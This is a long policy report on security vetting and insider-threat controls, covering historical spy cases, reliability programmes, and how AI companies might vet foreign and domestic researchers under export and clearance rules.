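Herbig studied 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015, for the Pentagon's research centre on personnel security. Of these, 186 committed what she calls classic espionage, which means passing or trying to pass controlled national security information, usually classified, to a foreign government. Of those 186 people, 134 (72%) held a clearance when they began, and another ten used knowledge or material from a clearance they had once held. Twenty more relied on an accomplice with access. Only 13 are known to have had no clearance and no such accomplice.

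Cleared people commit most espionage because they have access to the secrets, much as bank staff commit most embezzlement from banks. The figure is therefore not evidence that they are especially treacherous. It does show that vetting at entry failed to stop most of the spies who were later caught, but not how many other would-be spies vetting turned away.

The share of offenders without a clearance rose from 18% of those who began before 1980 to 43% of those who began after 1989. Over the same period, Herbig notes, the authorities increasingly treated other offences as espionage, such as breaking export controls or stealing trade secrets. People can commit those without seeing a classified document, so at least part of the rise may be due to this change rather than to better vetting.

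Her figures also allow a rough guess at prevalence. Of the offenders who began between 1990 and 2015, 37 held clearances, or roughly one in 100,000 of a cleared workforce of about four million. Some spies must have gone uncaught, but even if the true number is ten times as high, the prevalence is one in 10,000, a tenth of what the polygraph example assumes. At that prevalence, the sensitive setting would give an agency about 2,000 suspects for each real spy.

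Some offenders were already working for another country when they applied for a government job, as Montes was. Entry checks are well suited to catching such people, and sometimes do. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver, a young American who had studied in Shanghai, $70,000 to seek a job with access to secrets. He failed the State Department's entrance examination twice and then applied to the CIA, hiding his Chinese contacts and the money. The authorities arrested him in 2010, while he was still an applicant, and he never saw a classified document. Herbig thinks the CIA had probably seen through his lies well before it gave him a polygraph.

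Many others seem to have changed after they were cleared. More than half of the offenders who began after 1989 were at least 40, an age by which many people have spent years in their careers. Herbig looked for personal troubles in the six months before each person began. She found reports of debt problems for 68 of the 209 (33%), marital problems for 20, an affair for 20, and separation or divorce for 19. An immediate financial crisis seems to have set off the crime in 16 cases, and a conflict at work or with another person in another 16. These are probably undercounts, because she had to rely on press reports and court papers, which often leave out a defendant's private life.

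There is a good case for continuing to vet people after they are cleared. Suppose a quarter of future spies are already disloyal when they apply. An entry check that catches 80% of those people stops only 20% of all future spies, and even a perfect check would stop only 25%. Continuous vetting could catch some of the others.

But continuous vetting also looks for rare spies using common problems such as debt and divorce. Suppose a third of spies have debt problems, as in Herbig's data, and a tenth of loyal employees do too. With one spy per 1,000 staff, about one indebted employee in 300 would be a spy. False alarms also accumulate over time, so a system that wrongly flags 1% of loyal people each year would flag nearly 10% of them at least once in ten years.

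Vetting also relies on signs that some spies don't show. Financial checks are best at finding people who need money or suddenly have a lot of it, but 68% of the offenders who began after 1989 received no payment. Others can get around the rules on reporting foreign contacts. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor who worked on cyber defence at a US military headquarters in Hawaii, held a Top Secret clearance with access to SCI. In 2011, he began an affair with a Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information about nuclear war plans and missile defences. He listed her on his disclosure forms but changed her name to a man's.

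### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs became the most damaging spy in the history of nuclear weapons without a life crisis or debts. He joined the German Communist Party as a student in 1932 and fled to Britain the following year, after the Nazis took power. In 1934 the German consulate in Bristol told the local police that he was a communist. The police told MI5, the British security service, which gave little weight to the Nazi government's claim about one of its opponents. Fuchs took a doctorate in physics at Bristol and moved to Edinburgh. In 1940 the British interned him as an enemy alien and shipped him to Canada, but they soon let him return.

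In 1941 the physicist Rudolf Peierls recruited Klaus Fuchs, a fellow refugee from Germany, to the British atomic bomb project. Vetting then mostly meant checking MI5's files for a person's name, and the files contained a correct warning about Fuchs. Officials knew about the warning but let him start because the project badly needed physicists and the evidence seemed thin. Before the end of the year, Fuchs had offered his services to Soviet intelligence.

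Klaus Fuchs went to the United States in late 1943 with a group of British scientists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, accepted Britain's assurance that it had checked them, so the Americans did not investigate Fuchs. From August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos on implosion, the technique of using explosives to squeeze plutonium until it sets off a nuclear explosion. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb. Security officers did not suspect him, though they were closely watching J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, at the time.

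After the war Fuchs became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. MI5 reviewed his case again, opened his letters for a while and found nothing. Codebreaking eventually exposed him. In 1949 American analysts deciphering wartime Soviet telegrams found traces of a spy in the bomb project, and the details fitted Fuchs. He confessed in January 1950, and a court gave him 14 years in prison, the longest sentence the law allowed.

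Britain had taken in many refugees from Hitler, quite a few of whom had belonged to left-wing parties, and nearly all of them were loyal to the country that had sheltered them. This made the consulate's report harder for MI5 to judge at the time than it is in hindsight. Keeping out every refugee with a communist past would have stopped Fuchs, but also a good number of people who never betrayed anyone. If Britain had instead kept out Germans, it would have lost Peierls, whose calculations with Otto Frisch in 1940 helped persuade the government that a bomb was possible.

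The officials' worse mistake was to stop investigating. They had a specific warning about one man and could have inquired further among people who had known him in Germany and in exile. Instead they weighed the warning once, against an urgent need for his skills, and later officials mostly relied on his trouble-free record in secret work. In the early 1950s Britain introduced "positive vetting" for its most sensitive posts, in which investigators actively look into a person's life and beliefs. Developed Vetting is its modern successor.

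### Bruce Ivins

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. After one of the largest investigations in its history, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1980. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a government employee whose job was to help protect the country against anthrax.

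No court tested the case against Ivins, who killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the investigation in February 2010, stating that he had acted alone. The FBI had earlier spent years pursuing Steven Hatfill, who had also worked at Fort Detrick. The government eventually cleared Hatfill and agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

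The scientific evidence against Ivins was partly genetic. When microbiologists grew spores from the letters, some colonies looked unusual, and they traced the difference to particular mutations. They developed tests for four of these mutations and applied them to samples of the same strain, Ames, from laboratories around the world. The results pointed towards RMR-1029, a flask of spores that Ivins was responsible for at Fort Detrick.

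The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI requested, found that the anthrax letters contained the Ames strain and that the genetic results were consistent with the flask as the source, but that the link was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture, and investigators had not rigorously explored this possibility. The instructions given to laboratories for preparing their samples were also too loose to guarantee a fair comparison.

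Even if the spores in the letters descended from those in the flask, they did not come straight from it, so somebody must have grown a fresh batch. The committee estimated that this took anywhere from two or three days to several months, so it could not determine from the science whether one person working late in the laboratory would have had enough time. The committee did not consider the rest of the criminal evidence and took no view on whether Ivins was guilty.

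A second group looked at Ivins himself. In 2009 a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, ordered a review by a panel made up mostly of psychiatrists, Lawfare reports. The panel studied his medical records and found the FBI's case persuasive, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011). That opinion deserves some caution because the psychiatrists already knew whom the FBI had accused, and their chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had consulted for the FBI during the investigation, according to ABC News (2011).

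The panel's findings about vetting are more reliable because they do not depend on who sent the letters. About a year before the Army hired him, Ivins saw a psychiatrist and revealed a side of himself that she found dangerous. He later gave her name on his disclosure forms, but CBS News reports that background investigators never interviewed her or looked at her records. The panel believed that his history would have disqualified him from even a Secret clearance if officials had known about it.

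It is unclear what clearance he held in 2001. An Army spokeswoman told CBS News that the Army granted him one in September 2004, three years after the attacks and during the FBI's investigation. He needed access to the spores, not to secrets, to do harm. He lost access to the Ames strain in November 2007, after the FBI searched his house, and to all laboratories in March 2008, after he failed to report an accident promptly.

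If Ivins was guilty, a stricter reading of his file would probably have prevented the attack. But most people with a history of mental illness are harmless, and an agency that refused all of them would lose many good scientists and discourage the rest from seeing doctors. SEAD 4, the American vetting standard, avoids this by not treating counselling alone as a reason for suspicion. Ivins's psychiatrist had much more specific information than the fact that he had been her patient, and investigators could have learned it only by asking her.

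### Reliability programmes for dangerous work

A security clearance is meant to protect information. For people who could directly cause a disaster, American officials have added checks that focus more on health and behaviour than on loyalty.

The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear explosives or with enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium to make a bomb, and some of the guards. The department created it in 2004 by merging two earlier programmes. Participants generally need a Q clearance before they start and a new review every year. For the review, their supervisor reports on their behaviour, a doctor and a psychologist assess their physical and mental health, security staff go over their file, and a manager considers all the reports together. Participants also take drug and alcohol tests without notice at least once a year. A supervisor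 who has reason to doubt someone's reliability must take them off the work immediately, without waiting for proof of a problem.

This design suits what Herbig found about lives that go wrong in mid-career. It also handles false alarms better than a clearance decision does. If an employee who is going through a bad divorce spends three weeks at a desk and then returns to the vault, a mistaken alarm has done little harm, so managers can act on weak signs. This works only while employees believe they will get their jobs back. If removal ends careers, people will hide their drinking or depression, and their friends will help them hide it.

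Congress took a different approach to biology after the anthrax letters. Under laws it passed in 2001 and 2002, anyone who wants to handle a pathogen or toxin on the government's list of "select agents" must first pass a security risk assessment. The FBI searches criminal, immigration and other databases for specific disqualifying facts, such as a serious conviction, unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge or a past commitment to a mental institution. Approval lasts up to three years.

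The assessment is quick and the same for everyone, but it would not have identified Ivins in time. Private visits to a psychiatrist are not in the databases it checks, and he was not committed to a hospital until 2008, the year he died. He kept his access to anthrax for several years after the assessments became compulsory, so he presumably passed one. Since 2012, the government has also required laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, to assess each person's suitability before giving them access, watch for problems afterwards, and provide a way for colleagues to report concerns.

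Incident counts cannot show that either programme works, because serious attacks by insiders were already very rare before the programmes began. The better argument for them is that they target the points where earlier checks failed. Testers of AI models face nothing comparable. NIST required the scientist who would evaluate biological models to pass a suitability check and a drug test and complete some paperwork, none of which would reveal that a tester had begun to become unstable a year after starting.

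### Warning signs and deterrence

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, two scholars of nuclear security, collected cases from spy agencies, armies, banks and nuclear plants to find out why organisations miss dangerous insiders. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, warn managers not to assume that background checks will solve the problem. The checks often miss things, and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests. Some employees turn to crime only after years in the job. Leonid Smirnov was a trusted veteran of a Russian nuclear facility when he stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium in 1992. Others may have no wish to do harm until someone threatens their family. In 2004 thieves in Northern Ireland took the families of two bank managers hostage and made off with £26 million from a vault that only the two managers could open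 together. (Prosecutors later accused one of them of being in on the plot, but he was acquitted.)

Many of these organisations had plenty of warning. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers in front of his colleagues for years before he shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. The Army didn't remove him because the procedure was tedious and lengthy, he was about to transfer to another base, and psychiatrists were in short supply. His written evaluations stayed positive. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of the culprits had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand.

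That last figure doesn't show how likely a worrying employee is to be dangerous, because the study covered only people who committed sabotage and left out employees who worried their colleagues but did no harm. If 97% of saboteurs and 5% of everyone else cause concern, and one employee in 1,000 is a saboteur, then only about one worrying employee in 50 is dangerous. Managers should still look into reports of concern, since a conversation takes little time, but they should not treat the reports as proof.

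Colleagues are often unwilling to report each other. In a 1994 poll, about half of Americans said that someone who sees a co-worker break security rules should report it at once, and about half said they should speak to the person first. Herbig notes that employees in later focus groups promised to report conduct that was serious and clearly connected with security, such as keeping classified papers at home, but were much less willing to report a colleague's drinking or marriage trouble. Agencies will probably learn more by giving staff a short list of security breaches to report than by telling them to report anything odd.

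Defenders of vetting can reasonably reply that these failures are a biased sample. Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because something had gone wrong, and Herbig's 209 offenders are by definition people whom vetting did not stop in time. Successful vetting usually leaves nothing to count. A person with something to hide may see the questionnaire and apply for a different job, and a clerk tempted to sell a document may decide against it because a polygraph is due. If a country abolished vetting because most known spies had passed it, it might soon hire people whom vetting had kept away.

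The National Research Council accepted part of this argument even for the polygraph, which it otherwise criticized harshly. It thought the test probably deterred some security violations and some unsuitable applicants, and led people to admit things they would otherwise have kept quiet. But it noted that these benefits depend on people believing that the polygraph works, whether or not it does. That makes them risky to rely on, because officials can come to believe it too and may then relax other precautions, while spies who know the research will not be frightened.

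Robert Hanssen, the FBI official who spied for Moscow, shows that a polygraph requirement can deter someone without preventing espionage. The test evidently worried him, because he avoided moves within the bureau that would have required one, but he kept spying in the jobs he had. He also searched the FBI's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

Vetting may also deter honest people. The National Research Council warned that agencies could lose highly skilled staff who were wrongly failed by a polygraph or feared that they might be. An AI researcher with a good job at a company has less reason than most to accept that risk. Nobody can count the honest people or the spies who never apply, so nobody knows which group is larger.

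Vetting is therefore worth keeping as a deterrent, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard. Deterrence probably works best on people who would weigh the risks and have a lot to lose. It is less likely to stop someone acting on conviction, as Fuchs was, or a man obeying the kidnappers who hold his wife. Measures that limit what one person can do work whatever the person's motive. Bunn and Sagan recommend several overlapping layers of protection, strong enough to withstand a small group of insiders acting together. For a team that tests AI models, that could mean that no single employee can copy a model's weights, that the system logs every attempt, and that someone outside the team reads the logs.

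## Can foreign researchers be vetted instead of excluded?

An AI company could keep most of its jobs open to foreign researchers by vetting them according to what they can access. Logs and limits on copying work on employees of any nationality, but American law restricts foreigners regardless of their conduct. They cannot hold a security clearance, and under export law a conversation with one of them in a San Francisco office can count as an export. Vetting therefore cannot open classified government testing to them unless the law changes.

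### How many researchers are foreign

In July 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It combined lists of the 100 most-published researchers, the 100 most-cited and the 100 with the highest h-index, which reflects both output and citations. The lists overlapped, leaving 217 people. Of these, 50 came from China, 14 from India, 10 from Britain and 9 from Taiwan.

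The 70% figure is at best a rough guide to today's AI companies. The papers date from 2010 to 2021, about three-quarters of the researchers held university posts, and most were late in their careers or had retired. The figure also includes people who have since become US citizens and can get clearances. For export law, the relevant number is how many employees are neither citizens nor permanent residents, which the companies do not publish.

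The think tank MacroPolo looked instead at people with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among top researchers working in the United States, the share with a first degree from a Chinese university rose from 27% in 2019 to 38% in 2022, when 37% had one from an American university, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. A first degree is an imperfect measure of nationality. Brookings points out that this method counts someone who grew up in Nanjing and then studied at Berkeley as American talent.

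More recent figures suggest that most Chinese researchers who came to America have stayed, but that fewer now leave China. Of about 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87% were still in the country in 2025, according to a count by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, cited by Military Times. Over the same period, the share of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors who were in China rose from about 30% to 68%, according to the Economist. American policy may be one reason fewer leave. Several Chinese engineers and researchers told the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that US customs officers had confiscated and searched devices belonging to them or to people they knew. But Chinese laboratories have also improved a great deal, and these figures don't show how much either factor contributed.

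### Why a foreigner cannot hold a clearance

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, reserves clearances for US citizens, as ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* explains. Permanent residents are ineligible no matter how long they have lived in the US.

The Limited Access Authorization is a narrow exception for employees of government contractors. US federal regulations (eCFR) allow one only if the foreigner has unique or unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs, and if no "cleared or clearable" citizen is readily available. The second condition is hard to meet because an American expert who has never applied for a clearance may still count as "clearable".

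The authorization goes no higher than Secret, covers one programme or project and ends when the work does, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. It never covers Restricted Data, intelligence information or anything that American officials have not cleared for release to the person's own country. The contractor must first obtain an export licence or official approval to share the information with a foreigner. The employee then undergoes the kind of investigation that a citizen would need for Top Secret.

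A Canadian specialist might therefore be able to test a model on Secret logistics data that the United States was willing to share with Canada. She could not take the CAISI cyber job that required immediate access to classified intelligence, or test at Livermore whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon. A longer interview or a closer review of her finances would not make her eligible for those jobs. She would have to become a US citizen unless the president changed the citizenship rule.

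### Exports that never leave the building

Most foreign researchers at AI companies never need a clearance, but export law can still affect them. When someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country of nationality, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee.

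Suppose an engineer in Austin shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague who has a work visa. Legally, she has exported the design to India, and she may have needed a licence. If her colleague had a green card, showing him the design would not count as an export.

Two sets of regulations apply. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mostly cover civilian technology that also has military uses. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and technical data about them. Both generally exclude information that is already public, so a company need not worry about a model explaining a textbook to a foreign employee.

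AI models make these rules harder to apply because they can produce controlled information that the company did not have on file. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* gives the example of testing a model for chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber risks, which could release controlled information to the tester. The tester may not know what kind of information it is until it appears.

### Eighteen days in June

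In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two AI models, regardless of what they produced. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic publicly launched Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for something it could otherwise export freely. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before it gave any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or a second model, Mythos 5.

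Lutnick said he worried that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Kim (2026) reports in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* that Reuters obtained the letter. The department acted after another company claimed to have found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order*.

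Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone late that night. Its foreign staff lost access along with the customers. The order's effect on employees with green cards is less clear. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the company described a ban on "any foreign national". In ordinary speech that phrase includes permanent residents, but the export law term "foreign person" does not.

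Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after about two weeks of negotiation during which the department authorised release to some trusted partners. His letter said Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, even for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

For 18 days, a British safety researcher at Anthropic had been under the same restriction as a Chinese one, and neither could be exempted for having a clean record or a harmless job. This was at least quick as an emergency measure, and officials may have had reasons they did not publish. But the department lifted the controls only on those two models, so it could impose them on the next model, at Anthropic or elsewhere. Officials had earlier floated the idea of barring foreign employees of American AI companies from all frontier models, according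 to reporting by The Information that Just Security cites. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that month.

### Vetting people by what they can reach

A week before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had offered AI companies help with vetting. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, he gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced technology. These partnerships may include, among other things, "assisting with personnel vetting". He did not specify whom the government would vet, what standard it would use or whether anyone who failed could appeal.

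Just Security argues that companies should use this help as part of a technology control plan, a written procedure for deciding who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. Chip makers, defence contractors and universities have relied on such plans for decades. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Most companies log who opens which file, but an AI company would also have to log its staff's prompts to unreleased models and the outputs.

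As with government jobs, the depth of vetting would depend on how much harm a person's access could do. An AI company would be wise to vet its American staff too, as French restricted research zones vet French citizens. An American who can steal a model is as much of a risk as a foreigner who can, and the 209 offenders in Herbig's study of espionage were Americans.

Lin is a hypothetical Chinese citizen with a doctorate from Michigan and a US work visa. Her parents live in Nanjing, and she phones them every Sunday. Under the graded plan, her prospects depend heavily on which job she does.

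If Lin is an ordinary engineer who writes billing software, the company confirms her immigration status and checks her name against the government's lists of restricted people. It does not look into her parents. Most employees would need no further vetting. She can use the models available to the public, but the company's systems block her access to unreleased models and the results of weapons tests.

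**A weapons-risk evaluator.** Now suppose Lin tries to make an unreleased model explain how to produce a nerve agent or break into a power company's network. The plan calls for a review of her "substantive contacts", a test borrowed from the arms regulations. The reviewer looks for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties there, and other signs that she might pass information on. (The State Department wrote this test for foreign firms that already have permission to hold American defence data. An American AI company can borrow the questions but does not get the permission.)

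Lin fails on a literal reading because she talks to two Chinese nationals every Sunday. Almost any Chinese citizen with living parents would fail too, so a reviewer who stopped there would in effect be excluding people by nationality. To be worth doing, the review has to establish who the contacts are and what they could ask of her, because a retired bus driver and a nurse are very different from an uncle who recruits engineers for a military laboratory.

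**A holder of model weights.** The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone who copies them has more or less copied the model. Just Security suggests adapting the government's clearance guidelines, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, for the few people who can move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards. Lin's parents would matter much more in this job, since somebody could threaten them to pressure her. The company might reasonably turn her down, as a government agency might turn down a citizen with the same family.

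A company would also need government help to do this properly, because it can ask Lin about her relatives but cannot look them up in intelligence files.

### California law and the arms regulations

Most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act bars employers from secretly paying an outside firm to investigate job applicants. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the applicant's written permission and let them ask for a copy of the report. A suspected foreign agent would therefore learn of the inquiry and could see what it found. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a non-profit organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence.

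The government could avoid the problem by keeping the sensitive material and giving the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override these parts of state law for a small set of sensitive AI jobs. Just Security favours both. Both measures would probably work, but they would leave Lin worse off. The right to a copy lets an applicant discover that an investigator has confused her with someone of the same name. If the government tells the company only "not recommended", its managers cannot explain the decision to her and may not understand it themselves.

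The California rules are less of an obstacle to vetting ordinary engineers, because a company can check their visas and search the restricted lists itself. It should still ask everyone in the same job the same questions, because asking only Chinese-born staff about relatives abroad could lead to a claim of national-origin discrimination.

The arms regulations are a harder barrier because no amount of vetting can overcome them. For technology under the EAR, the company can apply for a licence for Lin. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials examine for signs that she might pass the technology on. They can attach conditions to their approval, and she must stay away from the controlled work until they decide. Nationals of partner countries can sometimes use an exception instead of a licence. Chinese nationals have no comparable exception, although China is the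 largest foreign source of leading AI researchers.

Under ITAR, the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. When Lin questions a model about nerve agents, nobody can be sure in advance whether its answer will count as EAR technology or ITAR technical data. The safe course is to keep her out of that test, even if her review found nothing wrong. She could still work on other parts of the model, and a British colleague with a similar record might be able to take her place. The graded plan therefore does exclude some people by nationality, but from a few tests rather than from the company.

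### What the espionage cases show

Supporters of excluding foreign researchers can point to prosecutions for trade secret theft. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He took thousands of pages about Google's AI technology for China's benefit, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A grand jury has also indicted three Silicon Valley engineers on charges of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. The allegations, which have not been proved, include the transfer of confidential data to Iran and other places, according to the department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

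On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that he pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

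The complaint against an OpenAI engineer accused of trying to record confidential meetings does not explain what he might have wanted with the recordings, and OpenAI found no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. The authorities have not publicly established that a foreign government was involved, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

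The case does expose a weakness in vetting people only by their access to models, because an ordinary engineer who passes the lightest checks can still get near a room where executives discuss unreleased research. But prosecutors allege that the engineer had no permission to enter the room, and it had no camera when the recorder was planted. Restricting entry to people with business there might have stopped whoever planted it, regardless of nationality.

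Banning foreign researchers would not stop spies from targeting a company's senior staff. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, told Reuters that about 90% of the companies he knows completely ignore the risk that a spy will get close to an executive. Some of the leading AI companies have begun hiring former intelligence officers, partly to watch for such approaches.

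Prosecutions also cannot show how common theft is among foreign staff, because they leave out everyone who stole nothing. If one foreign employee in 1,000 were a spy and one American in 10,000, a company with 400 foreign and 600 American employees would have, on average, 0.4 spies among the foreigners and 0.06 among the Americans. These rates are invented, and they assume that foreigners are ten times as likely to be spies. Dismissing every foreigner would remove nearly nine-tenths of the risk, but the company would lose 999 loyal people for each spy.

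Only a few employees are in a position to steal the company's best model. If any employee could, excluding all 400 foreign staff might be justified. But if 20 people have access to the weights and eight of them are foreign, the company can protect the weights from foreign staff by moving those eight to other work and keeping the other 392 foreign employees.

### When the state gets it wrong

The calculation leaves out what the dismissed people do next. Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935, became a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He was cleared for secret military work even though he was a Chinese citizen, which today's rules would not allow. In 1950 the government revoked his clearance, alleging that he had been a Communist Party member, which he denied.

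Qian then tried to leave for China. Officials detained him and kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They let him go in 1955, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

Nobody can know whether Qian would have stayed in America if he had kept his clearance, and China also had Soviet help with its first missiles. Even so, it is hard to see how the decision served the United States, whether or not he was loyal. The government drove out one of its best rocket scientists and gave a rival his training and talent. An AI researcher who lost her job over her nationality would also take her knowledge of training models with her, and she probably wouldn't have to wait five years to use it, as Qian did.

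The China Initiative is a more recent warning. The Justice Department ran it from 2018 to 2022 to stop economic espionage and the theft of technology for China. Military Times counts 77 cases, about 30% of which concerned academics accused of hiding Chinese partners or funding. Often the rules had not required them to disclose these ties, or the ties did not exist. Prosecutors dropped nearly all the charges against the dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists they had accused. A jury did convict the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who had lied to Pentagon investigators about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. Lieber is American, so a ban on foreign researchers would not have excluded him.

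The initiative also covered company insiders and hackers, so its record with academics does not show that the threat was imaginary. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities blames the mistakes on the use of factors such as nationality, affiliation and shared authorship in place of evidence. Investigators took a joint paper as proof that two people had worked closely together, or treated an old connection as a current one. The substantive-contacts test could go wrong in the same way, because it also starts from whom a person knows.

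Weak vetting is also risky. A Pentagon inspector general found that two officials were responsible for vetting more than 27,000 academic research awards for foreign ties. About 80% of the Air Force transactions in the inspector's sample lacked documents that could have revealed a problem. The Pentagon now plans to screen researchers by computer, but it will not disclose the criteria.

Software can repeat the old errors faster. Staff of a House committee used AI tools on a report about Pentagon-funded research with Chinese partners. The report named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors and no federal money. David Cattler, who ran DCSA until September 2025, thinks automated tools are very useful for finding patterns in large datasets, but wants human analysts to judge context and intent. If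 a program flagged Lin for a paper she had written with someone in Wuhan, an analyst would have to read the paper, find out what the two had shared and give her a chance to explain.

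## How fast can a government bring researchers in, and what does speed cost?

Hearing an applicant's explanation takes time, but American clearances are slow even when the applicant has nothing to explain. GAO told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that agencies took an average of 206 days to finish the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret cases in early 2025, against a goal of 114 days. A government can shorten this wait by dropping checks, postponing them, or doing them before it needs the person. It can also keep every check and pay for more investigators.

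### How long a clearance takes

The 206-day average leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. Congress introduced this way of counting in 2004, and in 2026 the Performance Accountability Council began to replace it with an average over all cases. Between April and June 2026, DCSA's background investigations for Top Secret clearances and other high-risk jobs averaged 67 days by the old method and 82 by the new one. The slowest tenth must therefore have averaged about 217 days for the investigation alone. Applicants with foreign relatives or years abroad probably make up a good part of that tenth, and many AI researchers have such backgrounds.

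For the fastest 90% of cases, the whole process fell from 206 days in early 2025 to 148 in early 2026, still above the council's new target of 75. Contractors' employees, who would normally include an AI company's cleared staff, have waited longer. At the end of 2025, they waited an average of 227 days for Top Secret clearance and 156 for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026).

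The improvement may not last. DCSA's pending investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the spring quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The armed forces and other agencies had sent in more requests, and continuous vetting was producing more alerts that needed investigation. The number of alert cases waiting tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. Investigators working on these cases have less time for new applicants.

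All these numbers are somewhat uncertain. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) recalculated statistics from seven agencies that account for more than 90% of people with clearances, and found that 86% of the timeliness figures were wrong, a third of them by 20% or more. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that understated the wait, so the figures Congress and the public saw for 2020 to 2024 were often too low. Officials told GAO that they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards. The 206-day figure is therefore probably more reliable than earlier ones, but some of the apparent slowdown since 2022 may be due to the correction.

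The council also gave two different averages for how long Top Secret investigations took in January to March 2026, 57 days in one progress report and 90 days in the next. The lower figure may describe only the end of the quarter, when cases were moving fastest.

Britain has had delays too. In early 2023 the National Audit Office reported that UK Security Vetting, which handles most British cases, had been missing its targets for Developed Vetting. That finding is nearly four years old, and the British targets measure different things, so we cannot use it to tell which country is faster today.

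### The wait compared with the pace of AI

Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. Such estimates depend heavily on the tasks researchers choose to measure. If these estimates are right, a Top Secret case lasting 148 days takes about as long as one doubling in cybersecurity. If an agency decided to hire a cyber tester after seeing a worrying model, she would be testing that model's successors by the time she was cleared.

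Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Someone whose application for a Top Secret clearance began that day and took the average time could have expected a decision around 4 November, more than four months after the Commerce Department's export controls on the model ended. That wait is nearly five times as long as the 30-day period allowed for voluntary government testing.

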